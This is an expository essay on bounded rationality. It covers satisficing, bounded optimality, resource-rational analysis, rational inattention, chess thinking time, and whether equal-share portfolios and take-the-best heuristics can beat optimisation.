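The maximisers did 20% better if reward means salary, but the others may have done better if it means how good an experience is for the person having it. The survey can't establish that looking for the best job made anyone unhappy, since anxious people might be more inclined to check every vacancy. It also measured people's attitudes rather than how they decided when to stop looking. An optimal searcher in the standard model takes into account the time and effort of searching, so somebody who keeps comparing jobs long after it has stopped being worthwhile isn't searching optimally.

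### Taking less than the best

The philosopher Michael Slote argues that it can be rational to pass over a better option that one has already found, though people may rarely do so. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), he imagines a homeowner who gets a good offer and accepts it at once, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. He accepts because he is content with a good price, not because he is anxious or finds money matters unpleasant. In another of Slote's examples, someone who has had a decent lunch turns down a free snack she would enjoy, because she feels fine as she is.

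Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, answers with a different sale. Suppose two offers arrive together, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller one by saying it is good enough, because the larger one is good enough too. Whatever makes her prefer the larger offer is a reason to choose it, and she has no reason to choose the smaller one over it. Philip Pettit had made the same point in 1984.

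Slote replies that rational people don't always need a reason to choose one thing over another. A commuter may grab a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to say why she took that one. David Schmidtz agrees that this can be sensible, since she might miss her train if she stopped to compare blouses. But if she had already seen that another blouse was clearly better, her hurry wouldn't explain why she took the worse one.

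Schmidtz suspects that the homeowner who won't wait seems reasonable to us because, in real life, a seller who turns down a good offer may never see another. That risk may still influence our sympathy with him even when the example rules it out. This seems right, and the snack example is open to a similar doubt. The person may prefer not to eat between meals, or value being somebody who doesn't always want more. If so, she has chosen what she likes best, and a critic who counts only the pleasure of eating has misidentified her reward.

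Slote's further defence is that a reason can make an option attractive without making it compulsory. The extra $10,000 counts in favour of the larger offer, but a seller who takes the smaller one hasn't made a mistake. This defence works only if a rational person doesn't always have to do what she has most reason to do. Schmidtz thinks she does have to, at least when she recognises that her reasons for another option are clearly better. His view is more convincing for deliberate choices between two known options, because it is hard to see what the seller could say in favour of the smaller offer that wouldn't amount to preferring it after all.

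### Good enough as part of a plan

Schmidtz treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking, and thinks it makes sense because people have many goals. Somebody who wants a home also wants time for her work, her health and her children, and trying to find the best possible house might damage the rest of her life. So she limits the search with her whole life in mind. She can limit her effort by giving herself a month and taking the best house she has seen by then, or she can limit her demands by deciding what would be good enough and stopping when she finds it.

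The better rule depends on what she knows. If she can describe exactly what she wants, she may as well stop when she finds it. Schmidtz mentions the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first that had 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it. If she has only a vague idea of what she wants but can easily see what is available, a time limit is usually better. She can also switch between the rules. If she finds a satisfactory house within five minutes in an unfamiliar area, she may conclude that her standards were too low and raise them.

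It also matters how much is at stake. Few people care about the gap between adequate toothpaste and the best toothpaste, so it would be silly to test every brand. It would be nearly as silly to calculate the ideal moment to stop testing, which would require information about brands they haven't tried. (The next section takes up the problem of deciding how long to spend on deciding.)

Schmidtz distinguishes this account from optimal stopping with search costs included. The optimal searcher stops because she believes that looking further isn't worthwhile, whereas the satisficer stops because what she has found is good enough. They may buy the same house on the same day, but the optimal searcher needs an estimate of what further searching would bring, and often the only information available is whether the house is good enough.

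Schmidtz rejects the claim that people should look for the best option in every choice, but he keeps a version of the claim that they ought to maximise. In his view, satisficing is only ever a means, because anyone who settles for less than the best loses something and needs a reason to accept that. The reason comes from the aim of making life as a whole go as well as possible, which he doesn't think a rational person can sensibly give up for anything else.

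But there may be no best life to aim for. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day before drinking it. If he always waits, he never drinks it. A rule to choose the best day is useless, because each day is followed by a better one. He should set a deadline, such as New Year's Eve, and drink the wine then.

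People can also lack a best choice when their values conflict. Schmidtz opens his paper with someone who must either fight for a cause he believes in or stay with a family that needs him. His friends advise him to assign probabilities and utilities to the outcomes and multiply. He could make up the numbers, but he would have no reason to trust the answer. If neither goal is subordinate to the other, there may be no best choice for him to find, even with perfect information and unlimited time. He can still reject any plan that would fail both his cause and his family.

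## Maximising after counting the cost of thinking

Thinking takes time, even for someone who already has all the information she needs. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, repeats an example from the statistician I. J. Good. A perfectly rational person who is offered a bet on the millionth digit of π (counting the 3 at the start) should stake any amount on 5, because the answer follows from the definition of π. Most people would turn the bet down, and it would be odd to call them irrational for not working out the digit.

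Examples like this suggest what is probably the best defence of maximisation, that agents maximise over the procedures they can run, after subtracting the cost of running them. This combines two of the replies from the first section, that the critic has left out a cost and that the agent maximises over rules.

### The best program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare four standards for an intelligent agent. Here is what each would require of a chess program:

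- **Perfect rationality.** The program instantly plays the move with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. Since calculation takes time, no real program can do this except in trivial games.
- **Calculative rationality.** The program eventually finds the move that was best when it started thinking. It might take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- **Metalevel rationality.** For each move, the program carries out whichever calculations lead to the best result, counting the time they take.
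- **Bounded optimality.** The program plays at least as well as any other program that the same computer could run in the time allowed.

Metalevel rationality looks like the natural way to count the cost of thinking, but it has a cost of its own. To work out which lines of play are worth examining, the program has to calculate, and this problem is often harder than choosing the move. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore apply the maximisation to programs, which are all that a designer can choose anyway. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is how well it does with a given program in environment $E$, the bounded-optimal program is

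$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,E)$$

A slow program loses value because the world changes while it computes. A real machine can run only a finite set of programs, so at least one of them must be the best, and the machine can always meet this standard by running it.

Their main example is a machine that sorts letters by their handwritten postcodes. It has a fast neural network that takes 1 second and reads 80% of postcodes correctly, and a slow one that takes 4 seconds and reads 95%. It has to sort each letter before the next one arrives, which happens after 2 seconds half the time and after 5 seconds the other half. If the machine runs only the slow network, it sorts 47.5% of the letters correctly, because it runs out of time on half of them. With only the fast network, it sorts 80% correctly. It does best, at 87.5%, by running the fast network first and then using the slow network's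 answer if there is time. If the letters always came 4 seconds apart, the slow network alone would be best.

Even the best program puts some letters in the wrong bin. For each of those letters, some other program would have chosen the right bin, but no program that the machine can run sorts more letters correctly overall. The second premise of the case against maximisation, that capable agents often don't pick the best option, can therefore be true of an agent that maximises over programs.

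### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They value a mental procedure $h$ by the result it leads to, minus the cost of the time and attention it uses:

$$\text{value of } h=\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]$$

The optimal stopping rule for selling a house included the cost of waiting for another offer. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths also include the cost of thinking about the offers. They illustrate their five-step method with a betting game. Each bet's payoff depends on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Players know how likely each colour is but have to click to see each payoff.

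1. Describe the problem that the mind has to solve, which here is to choose a bet that pays well.
2. Specify which operations the mind can perform and what they cost. A player can look at a payoff, remember it and compare it with another, and each of these takes time.
3. Find the procedure with the highest value, given those operations and costs.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions are wrong, revise the description of the problem or of the mind's operations and start again. Stop when the model is realistic enough.

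When the stakes were low and one colour was much likelier than the others, a computer search for the best procedure found a rule that psychologists had not described before. The player looks only at the payoffs for the likeliest colour and takes the first bet that pays enough, for example 22 cents. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule in the kind of problem for which it is best. So a person who satisfices can also be maximising if we count the effort of thinking.

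Other experiments measured how close people come to the best procedure. Frederick Callaway and colleagues asked people to plan a route and charged them for uncovering the rewards along it. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between making good decisions and saving time, though only about 55% of their planning steps matched the best strategy. Many of the other steps must therefore have made little difference to how well they did. The 86% is hard to judge without knowing how a careless planner would have scored, because in some games almost any sensible plan does well.

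People can also look worse at maximising once their time is taken into account. When they judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn more by making many correct judgements quickly, they gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their earnings.

Edward Vul and colleagues used the time that thinking takes to explain probability matching in guesses about a biased coin. Suppose again that heads comes up 75% of the time, and that a person can imagine a toss in 1 second and enter a guess in 3. If she guesses whatever the first imagined toss shows, she makes about 16 correct guesses in 100 seconds. If she imagines three tosses and follows the majority, she is right 67% of the time instead of 62.5%, but makes only about 11 correct guesses. The quicker procedure gives more correct guesses in the same time, and it produces probability matching. The theory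 predicts that people will think more when more is at stake, and studies find that people move from matching towards always guessing the likelier side when researchers pay them more.

But if she always guessed heads, she wouldn't need to imagine anything, and she would make 25 correct guesses in the same time. So probability matching is the best procedure only if we assume that she has to decide by imagining tosses. The result of a resource-rational analysis depends heavily on what the researcher assumes in the second step.

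### Putting a price on precision

It is possible to count the cost of thinking without listing any mental operations. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, start from a default choice rule $q$, which gives the probability that the agent would choose each option without further thought. Thinking lets the agent use a different rule $p$, at a cost that depends on how far $p$ is from $q$. The agent maximises

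$$\sum_x p(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first term is expected utility. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two rules. It is zero when they are the same and increases as they move apart. A high $\beta$ means that thinking is cheap. The best rule is

$$p(x)=\frac{q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the agent's default is to toss a coin. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the better one. Raising $p$ by one percentage point always adds 0.01 to expected utility, but it costs more the closer $p$ is to 1. The gain and the cost balance when

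$$1=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the odds of choosing the better option are $e^\beta$ to 1. At $\beta=1$ the agent chooses it 73% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.73 and its thinking costs 0.11, for a net value of 0.62. At $\beta=3$ it chooses the better option 95% of the time, for a net value of 0.79. The table compares this with two simpler rules.

| Choice rule | Net value at $\beta=1$ | Net value at $\beta=3$ |
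|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best rule | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Always choose the better option | 0.31 | 0.77 |

At $\beta=1$, always choosing the better option is worse than tossing a coin. Unlike an ordinary maximiser, this agent needs some randomness in its choices, because it would lose more by thinking hard enough to avoid its last few mistakes than it loses by making them.

The agent's default also affects its choice. If habit alone would make it choose the worse option 90% of the time, it will choose the better one only 23% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 69% at $\beta=3$. A saver who has always kept her money in cash could stay mostly in cash for this reason, even if she would prefer shares after enough thought.

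The agent can choose this way without working out any of these probabilities. It picks an option at random from its default rule, always accepts it if it is worth 1, accepts it with probability $e^{-\beta}$ if it is worth 0, and otherwise picks again. At $\beta=1$ it accepts the worse option 37% of the time it comes up, and ends up with the better one 73% of the time.

This is a kind of satisficing with a random standard, and it works well when there are too many options to compare. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with utilities between 0 and 1 and an average utility of about one third. At $\beta=10$, an agent following this procedure would look at about 19 options on average before accepting one, and its choice would have a utility of about 0.89. With a billion options whose utilities were distributed the same way, it would still look at only about 19.

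### Choosing what to pay attention to

In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims applied a similar idea to attention in a theory called rational inattention. People choose how much to find out about their options, and the theory subtracts an amount from their payoff for each unit of information. Suppose an investor knows that one of two funds will pay 1 and the other 0, but not which. If each is equally likely to be the good one, the numbers are the same as before, so at $\beta=1$ she learns just enough to pick the good fund 73% of the time.

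In this theory the default rule is how often she chooses each fund on average. That depends on what is worth finding out, so the rule isn't fixed in advance. If she starts out 90% sure that fund A is the good one, she should buy A without looking at any information unless $\beta$ is above $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. At $\beta=3$ she looks at some information and buys B about 6% of the time.

An investor like this may ignore news for years, then start to follow it when the stakes rise. Lieder and Griffiths write that rational inattention can explain why people react to financial news slowly, randomly and sometimes abruptly. They say it can also explain why people may not spend less as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free. The theory can also explain why a new option sometimes makes an old one more popular. Suppose the investor ignores a fund that does well only in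 a boom, because it isn't worth finding out whether a boom is coming. If somebody offers her another fund that would do very well in a recession and very badly in a boom, she has a reason to find out. If she learns that a boom is coming, she buys the fund she used to ignore.

### The same rule from satisficing

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the same formula from satisficing. They study how robots can learn people's preferences from their behaviour, so they need a model of people who choose well but not perfectly. They assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible reward by a fixed amount. Many choice rules meet this condition. If three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, a person can average 0.79 by choosing the best option 79% of the time and the worst 21% of the time, or the best 58% of the time and the middle one 42% of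 the time.

To pick one rule, they use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random rule that meets the condition and so assumes as little as possible about the person. In the example, the person chooses the three options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The general solution is

$$p(x)\propto e^{\beta U(x)}$$

which is Ortega and colleagues' rule with an even default. The bigger the shortfall, the lower $\beta$ is.

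Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that this rule and satisficing are equivalent. Simon's house seller rejects every offer she considers too low, whereas Jeon and colleagues' condition limits only the average, which allows the person in the example to take the worst option 9% of the time. But their proof shows that this pattern of choices isn't by itself evidence that somebody is weighing the cost of thinking.

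Raising the stakes could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a person chooses an option worth 1 over one worth 0 in 73% of cases, and an experimenter doubles the value of the better option. If the person is balancing reward against the cost of thinking, she should now choose the better option 88% of the time. If she only wants to average at least 0.73, she could now choose by tossing a coin and average 1. People match less and maximise more when they are paid more, which counts in favour of a cost of thinking.

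### Deciding how to decide

An investor could spend an evening comparing funds. Whether the evening is well spent depends on how much the funds differ, which she could estimate in half an hour. But she would first have to decide whether to spend the half-hour, which also takes time. If she has to find the best way to think before she thinks, she can never start. Icard reports that many people have concluded from this regress that anyone who takes seriously the time and effort that thinking takes must give up on optimisation.

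The usual reply is that something else can do the optimising. The letter-sorting machine doesn't have to compute whether to run the fast network first, because its designer has already worked that out. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have done the same for people, who can then use a simple rule without searching for it. Finding the rule may take a lot of work, but using it can make up for that over thousands of decisions. An observer can also judge that an investor would have done better not to deliberate, even if the investor couldn't have calculated this herself.

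This reply stops the regress but gives up the claim that agents compute the maximum, and it leaves open how good the resulting rules are. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, think the regress means bounded optimality can only be an approximation. Some part of the agent has to be inflexible, such as a habit of never spending more than one evening on a financial decision. They describe six processes that can improve decisions: thinking, learning, development, market competition, cultural evolution and genetic evolution.

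But the best procedure may be too hard for any of these processes to find. If a procedure has 100 features, each of which can take two forms, there are about $10^{30}$ possible procedures, far too many for evolution to try. Evolution doesn't need to try them all, but without a shortcut it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. As Icard notes, critics have argued that if finding the best procedure is too hard for a person, it may well be too hard for evolution too. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's rules will not be perfectly resource-rational, and define a weaker standard for an agent with limited information about its environment.

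How close people come to this standard probably depends on the feedback they get. Bhui and colleagues contrast environments that give quick, complete and accurate feedback with those where it is late or misleading. New York taxi drivers learn every day what their hours earned, and experienced drivers come fairly close to maximising. A saver may choose a pension once and see the result 30 years later, too late to use what she has learned. She can borrow a rule from her parents or an adviser, but they have had few chances to test it either. This reply is least convincing for investing, the critics' leading example.

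### Costs that explain too much

Anyone who can freely choose the reward or the cost of thinking can make any behaviour look optimal. Suppose an investor sells all her shares in a panic. A defender of maximisation could say that panicking takes no thought and any other way of deciding would have been unbearably hard for her, so she did the best she could. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' paper, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that researchers have no principled way to choose the costs, and that different analyses make very different assumptions about them.

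The fifth step of resource-rational analysis makes this worry more serious. When a prediction fails, the researcher revises the problem or the limits on the mind, but not the assumption that the mind makes the best use of what it has. Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers must base the limits on evidence or test them, and can conclude that people fall well short. They also describe optimality as a methodological assumption, useful for producing hypotheses, and say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. This position is reasonable, but it mainly defends the usefulness of a maximising model and doesn't establish that people behave as if they maximise.

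A theory with adjustable costs can still make predictions if the costs stay the same from one choice to the next. Icard points out that researchers often estimate $\beta$ from data, but a single $\beta$ has to fit every procedure the agent might use. If somebody chooses the better of two options 73% of the time when the difference between them is 1, $\beta$ must be about 1, and she should choose the better option 95% of the time when the difference is 3. If she chooses it only 75% of the time, the model is wrong. A researcher could still save the theory by changing how it measures the cost of thinking, for example by counting mental steps instead of information.

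Experimenters can also set some of the costs themselves. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did this in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2017), which studies anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they think of. They suggest that people start from that number and adjust it until further adjustment isn't worth the time. In two experiments, they varied the cost of time and the cost of errors separately. People adjusted their estimates less when time cost more, and adjusted them further when errors cost more. The theory predicts both results, but so would almost any theory in which people hurry when time costs more.

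*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports a similar result from 99 people who chose repeatedly between uncertain options. Under time pressure, expected rewards influenced their choices less, and they repeated their earlier choices more often. An agent with a low $\beta$ would behave this way if its default were to repeat its last choice.

### Measuring the cost in advance

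A stronger test would measure the cost of thinking before looking at how long people think. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. Each player has a clock and loses if it runs out, so time spent on one move leaves less for later ones.

To estimate the benefit of thinking, the researchers used Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. They measured the benefit as the difference in the chance of winning between the move it chose after a very shallow search and the best move it found by searching 15 levels deep. Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In games where each player had ten minutes, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move if careful thought could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than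 if it made no difference. In one-minute games, they spent about 0.67 seconds more. Stronger players responded more to the benefit, though the difference was modest.

These players couldn't have known the exact benefit of thinking without first finding the best move. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the benefit a player might expect when several moves look about equally good at first glance. This estimate predicted thinking time better. Players slowed down in such positions even when the move that looked best at first turned out to be right.

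To estimate separately how much using up time hurts a player's chances, the researchers measured how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. They counted only moves where the opponent still had plenty of time. From this they could work out the longest time worth spending on a given improvement. The calculation correctly predicted that players would spend more time when thinking helped more, though the extra time would grow more and more slowly, and that they would think for longer in longer games.

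This is much better evidence than a cost chosen to fit the behaviour, but the model still has an adjustable part. To predict average thinking times, Russek and colleagues had to assume how long a person needs to find a better move. They multiplied the time Stockfish needed by 20,000, a number they chose freely. The study was also observational, and people may take longer over difficult choices for other reasons. In many simple tasks, response times rise with the number of options and the difficulty of the choice, which could produce the same flattening curve.

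The players also departed from the best policy in two ways. They should have moved faster as their clocks ran down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had prepared their openings. The total length of the game also affected their speed, even when the position, the possible benefit and the time left were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each kind of position in each format, then reuse it without checking the clock closely.

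## Simple rules that can beat optimisation

A chess player who reuses a habitual thinking time gives up a little accuracy to save effort. Someone who could think without effort would have no reason to make that trade. But Gerd Gigerenzer, the psychologist who studied the used-car dealers, and his colleagues argue that a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, can lead to better decisions than a rule that uses all of it. In 2009 he and Henry Brighton wrote that where this happens, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero" (quoted by Parpart, Jones and Love in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*).

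Gigerenzer's group calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment where it is used. On this view no rule, including estimating everything and then optimising, is good everywhere.

### Small worlds and large ones

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to choices where the probabilities aren't given. In his version, a person's preferences reveal her own probabilities as well as her utilities. But he meant the theory for what he called small worlds, in which a person can list every relevant possibility and think through the consequences of each act. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. Gigerenzer uses "small world" more narrowly, for situations in which the agent knows all the outcomes and their probabilities, and calls all other situations large worlds.

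The repeated coin bet is a small world. The investor knows the odds, so she can calculate that she should stake 25%, and no rule of thumb will make her wealth grow faster in the long run. The stock market is a large world. She has to estimate expected returns from past prices, the future may not resemble the past, and she won't have thought of everything that will affect returns, so the portfolio that looks best on her estimates may do badly.

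### Bias, variance and noise

Simple rules can win even when the future resembles the past. Suppose a fund has a constant expected return of 7% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An investor who doesn't know the 7% estimates it by averaging the last ten years' returns. Her method is right on average, but in any one decade it typically misses by $20/\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3 points. Her neighbour ignores the records and assumes that every fund returns 8%, so his estimate for this fund misses by only 1 point.

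Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance here is how much the predictions change from one sample of data to another, not how much the fund's returns vary. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

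| Prediction of next year's return | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last ten years | 0 | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Always 8% | 1 | 0 | 400 | 401 |

The neighbour predicts better, although his number is wrong. The investor would need 400 years of data to match him.

A rule with nothing to estimate has no variance, because it gives the same answer whatever happened in the past. Apart from noise, all of its error is bias. So it tends to predict better than an estimated rule when data are scarce and noisy and its built-in assumption isn't far wrong. If the fund's true return were 20%, the neighbour's squared bias would be 144, and the ten-year average would predict better.

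### Fourteen optimisers against equal shares

The main example in favour of simple rules in finance is equal division, or 1/N, which puts the same share of the money into each of $N$ assets. The idea is at least as old as the Talmud, which quotes a rabbi advising people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Markowitz, who invented portfolio optimisation, later told a journalist that he had split his own pension contributions equally between shares and bonds.

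*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The other measures were the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio and the amount of trading each model required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures.

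The models included Markowitz's original method, Bayesian versions designed to allow for errors in the estimates, and versions that banned short selling (selling borrowed assets). Each month, each model chose a portfolio using only earlier data, usually from the previous ten years. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's 2006 draft, *1/N*, gives monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's method both in this test and with hindsight, when it could use the whole dataset.

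| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz in practice | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the American market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Companies grouped by size and valuation, plus four standard factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Portfolios optimised with hindsight did far better than equal division, so the potential gain from optimising was large. But errors in the estimates more than cancelled that gain.

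A small error in estimating returns can make Markowitz's formula produce a much riskier portfolio. In an example from the draft, two funds each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best division is half and half. If the investor estimates the first fund's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money into it and sells short 535% in the other. Her true expected return is still 8%, but her standard deviation rises to about 26%. An error of this size is not unusual, since with ten years of data her estimate of the gap between the funds' expected returns would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points.

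DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data an optimiser needs. Let $S_*$ be the highest possible monthly Sharpe ratio and $S_e$ the ratio for equal division. If the investor already knows how the assets vary together and has to estimate only their expected returns, Markowitz's method does better on average once the number of months $M$ is large enough that

$$M>\frac{N}{S_*^2-S_e^2}$$

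Suppose the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and equal division has 0.12. An investor with 25 assets then needs about 3,100 months of data before she can expect optimising to beat equal division. With 50 assets she needs about 6,200 months, and with three only about 370. If the best portfolio's ratio were 0.30, she would need about 330 months for 25 assets. Optimising is therefore most promising when there are few assets, a long history of data, and a large gap between the best portfolio and equal division.

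The published estimates for the American market are about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Yuan and Zhou (2024) derived similar numbers by a different method in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. Both calculations assume that the market never changes, but data from 250 years ago would predate the New York Stock Exchange and be little help in choosing between today's technology shares.

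### Bad estimates or bad optimisers?

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the optimisers had lost because researchers gave them implausible forecasts. A model that extrapolates from a bad five years for shares may forecast that cash will beat shares. The three researchers built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets, using long-run averages or no return forecasts at all, and the optimised ones usually beat equal division. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) restated the argument and added that equal division implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless.

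The complaint about five-year forecasts is only partly fair to DeMiguel and his co-authors, who mainly used ten years of data and found similar results when they let the history keep growing. But the underlying criticism is still a good one, because ten-year averages are poor forecasts too, as the example of the fund shows. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) describes another objection to the 2009 study's design. When researchers gave the optimiser the same target return as equal division, it beat equal division on most of the same datasets.

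Results from both sides support discarding some of the data. One of Kritzman and colleagues' successful methods minimises risk and ignores expected returns. In DeMiguel and colleagues' tests, the optimisers that came closest to beating equal division, or sometimes did beat it, also tended to ignore expected returns. The two sides disagree about whether to discard the estimates of risk as well.

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, by Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, found that even a modest ability to forecast returns makes optimising worthwhile. But investors can't easily tell whether they have this ability, and the American households that traded most presumably overestimated theirs.

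### What newer studies find

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no model won on every dataset and measure, although more models beat equal division than before. Results varied widely between groups of assets. On one, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 and equal division had 0.19, while on another, Markowitz's method had 0.06 and equal division had 0.22.

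The strongest recent result for optimising comes from a problem with only three assets. Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026), in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, tested a monthly optimiser on American shares, American bonds and gold from 2006 to 2026. It forecast returns from 42 public indicators, estimated risk from the last 11 trading days, and could neither borrow nor sell short. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.08, compared with 0.73 for equal division, or 0.82 if the investor in equal shares also moved into cash when markets were volatile. (Annual ratios are about 3.5 times monthly ones.)

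That is a large gap, but twenty years is a short test. Devanathan and his co-authors didn't check whether the advantage over equal division could be luck. They also compared the method with a fixed mix of 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% gold, which had a ratio of 0.70. In their strictest test, they shuffled long blocks of the historical data 100 times and reran everything. The fixed mix did at least as well as the method in 48 of the 100 histories.

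Other studies have the same difficulty. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) found that 348 months of returns were too few to distinguish the methods it compared. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), AI agents helped to pick the shares, and 10 of 15 versions beat equal division between October 2021 and April 2024. The best version's lead had a p-value of 0.067, meaning that luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 7% of the time. Because this version was the best of 15, the p-value overstates the evidence.

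How well equal division works also depends on the market. To keep the holdings equal, an investor has to keep selling stocks that have grown in value and buying ones that have shrunk. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, note that this has historically earned more than holding companies in proportion to their size, but does worse when a few very large companies come to make up more of the market, as often happens in a bubble. Their optimiser, which moves money between the two strategies, earned more than either after trading costs in tests on data from 1995 to 2024.

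Equal division is a very good rule for an investor with many assets and no reliable forecasts. When there are few assets, careful optimisers can probably beat it, though rarely by enough to be sure the advantage is real. The recent evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that equal division beats optimising.

### Take-the-best

Outside finance, the best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose you have to guess which of two houses sold for more, and you know their living space, number of bedrooms, age and so on. Take-the-best ranks these cues by validity, which is how often each cue pointed to the more expensive house in past comparisons where the two houses differed on it. You look at the most valid cue first. If it favours one house, you choose that house and ignore the remaining cues. If it doesn't, you go on to the next cue.

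Researchers usually compare take-the-best with linear regression, which gives every cue a weight and adds them up. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the two on 20 real datasets, on topics from house prices to the sleeping time of mammals. On the cases used for fitting, regression got 77% right and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression got 68% right and take-the-best 71%. Regression had overfitted, so some of its weights reflected accidents in the sample.

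The advantage depends on having little data. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed the house-price data, which cover 22 houses and ten cues, take-the-best did better when both methods learned from 20 pairs of houses, but regression did better with 100 pairs. Take-the-best still has some variance because it has to learn the order of the cues and whether each one predicts a higher or lower price, but it has less to learn than regression does.

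How well take-the-best works also depends on the relative weights of the cues. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each outweighs all the later ones combined, so stopping at the first cue that distinguishes the houses never changes the answer. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, so take-the-best will sometimes be wrong.

### Simple rules as strong beliefs

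Parpart, Jones and Love accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. In their view, regression loses because it relies too heavily on the data. A Bayesian would combine the data with her prior beliefs, and she would arrive at the simple rules if that prior were infinitely strong.

Their first model adds a penalty to regression. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

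$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the cues, $y$ the outcomes, and $\theta$ is the strength of a prior belief that the weights are small. At $\theta=0$ this is ordinary regression. If the direction of each cue is known and $\theta$ grows without limit, the weights all shrink but become equal relative to one another. The model then just counts how many cues favour each house, a heuristic called tallying. A second model has a prior against correlations between cues, and take-the-best is its limit.

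In both models, a prior of moderate strength predicted better than the heuristic on all 20 datasets that Gigerenzer's group had used. This is strong evidence against the claim that minds would gain nothing from a more complex strategy.

The fund example shows how much the Bayesian stands to gain. Suppose that the expected returns of different funds are spread around 8% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who ignores the data and always says 8% has an average squared error of 4 in estimating a fund's expected return. Someone who trusts the ten-year average has an error of 40. The best method moves from 8% towards the ten-year average by only a fraction

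$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+40}\approx 0.09$$

so a fund that averaged 14% gets an estimate of about 8.5%. The error falls to 3.6. The Bayesian wins, as Parpart and colleagues say she must, but not by much.

She also has to get the prior right. If she believed that funds differ by 20 points instead of 2, she would move 91% of the way towards the ten-year average, and her error would be about 33, far worse than if she had ignored the data. Parpart and colleagues compared many strengths of prior and saw which did best on the test cases, but a person facing a new problem has to choose the strength before she knows the answers. The best defence of the simple rule is that in a large world she may have little to base that choice on.

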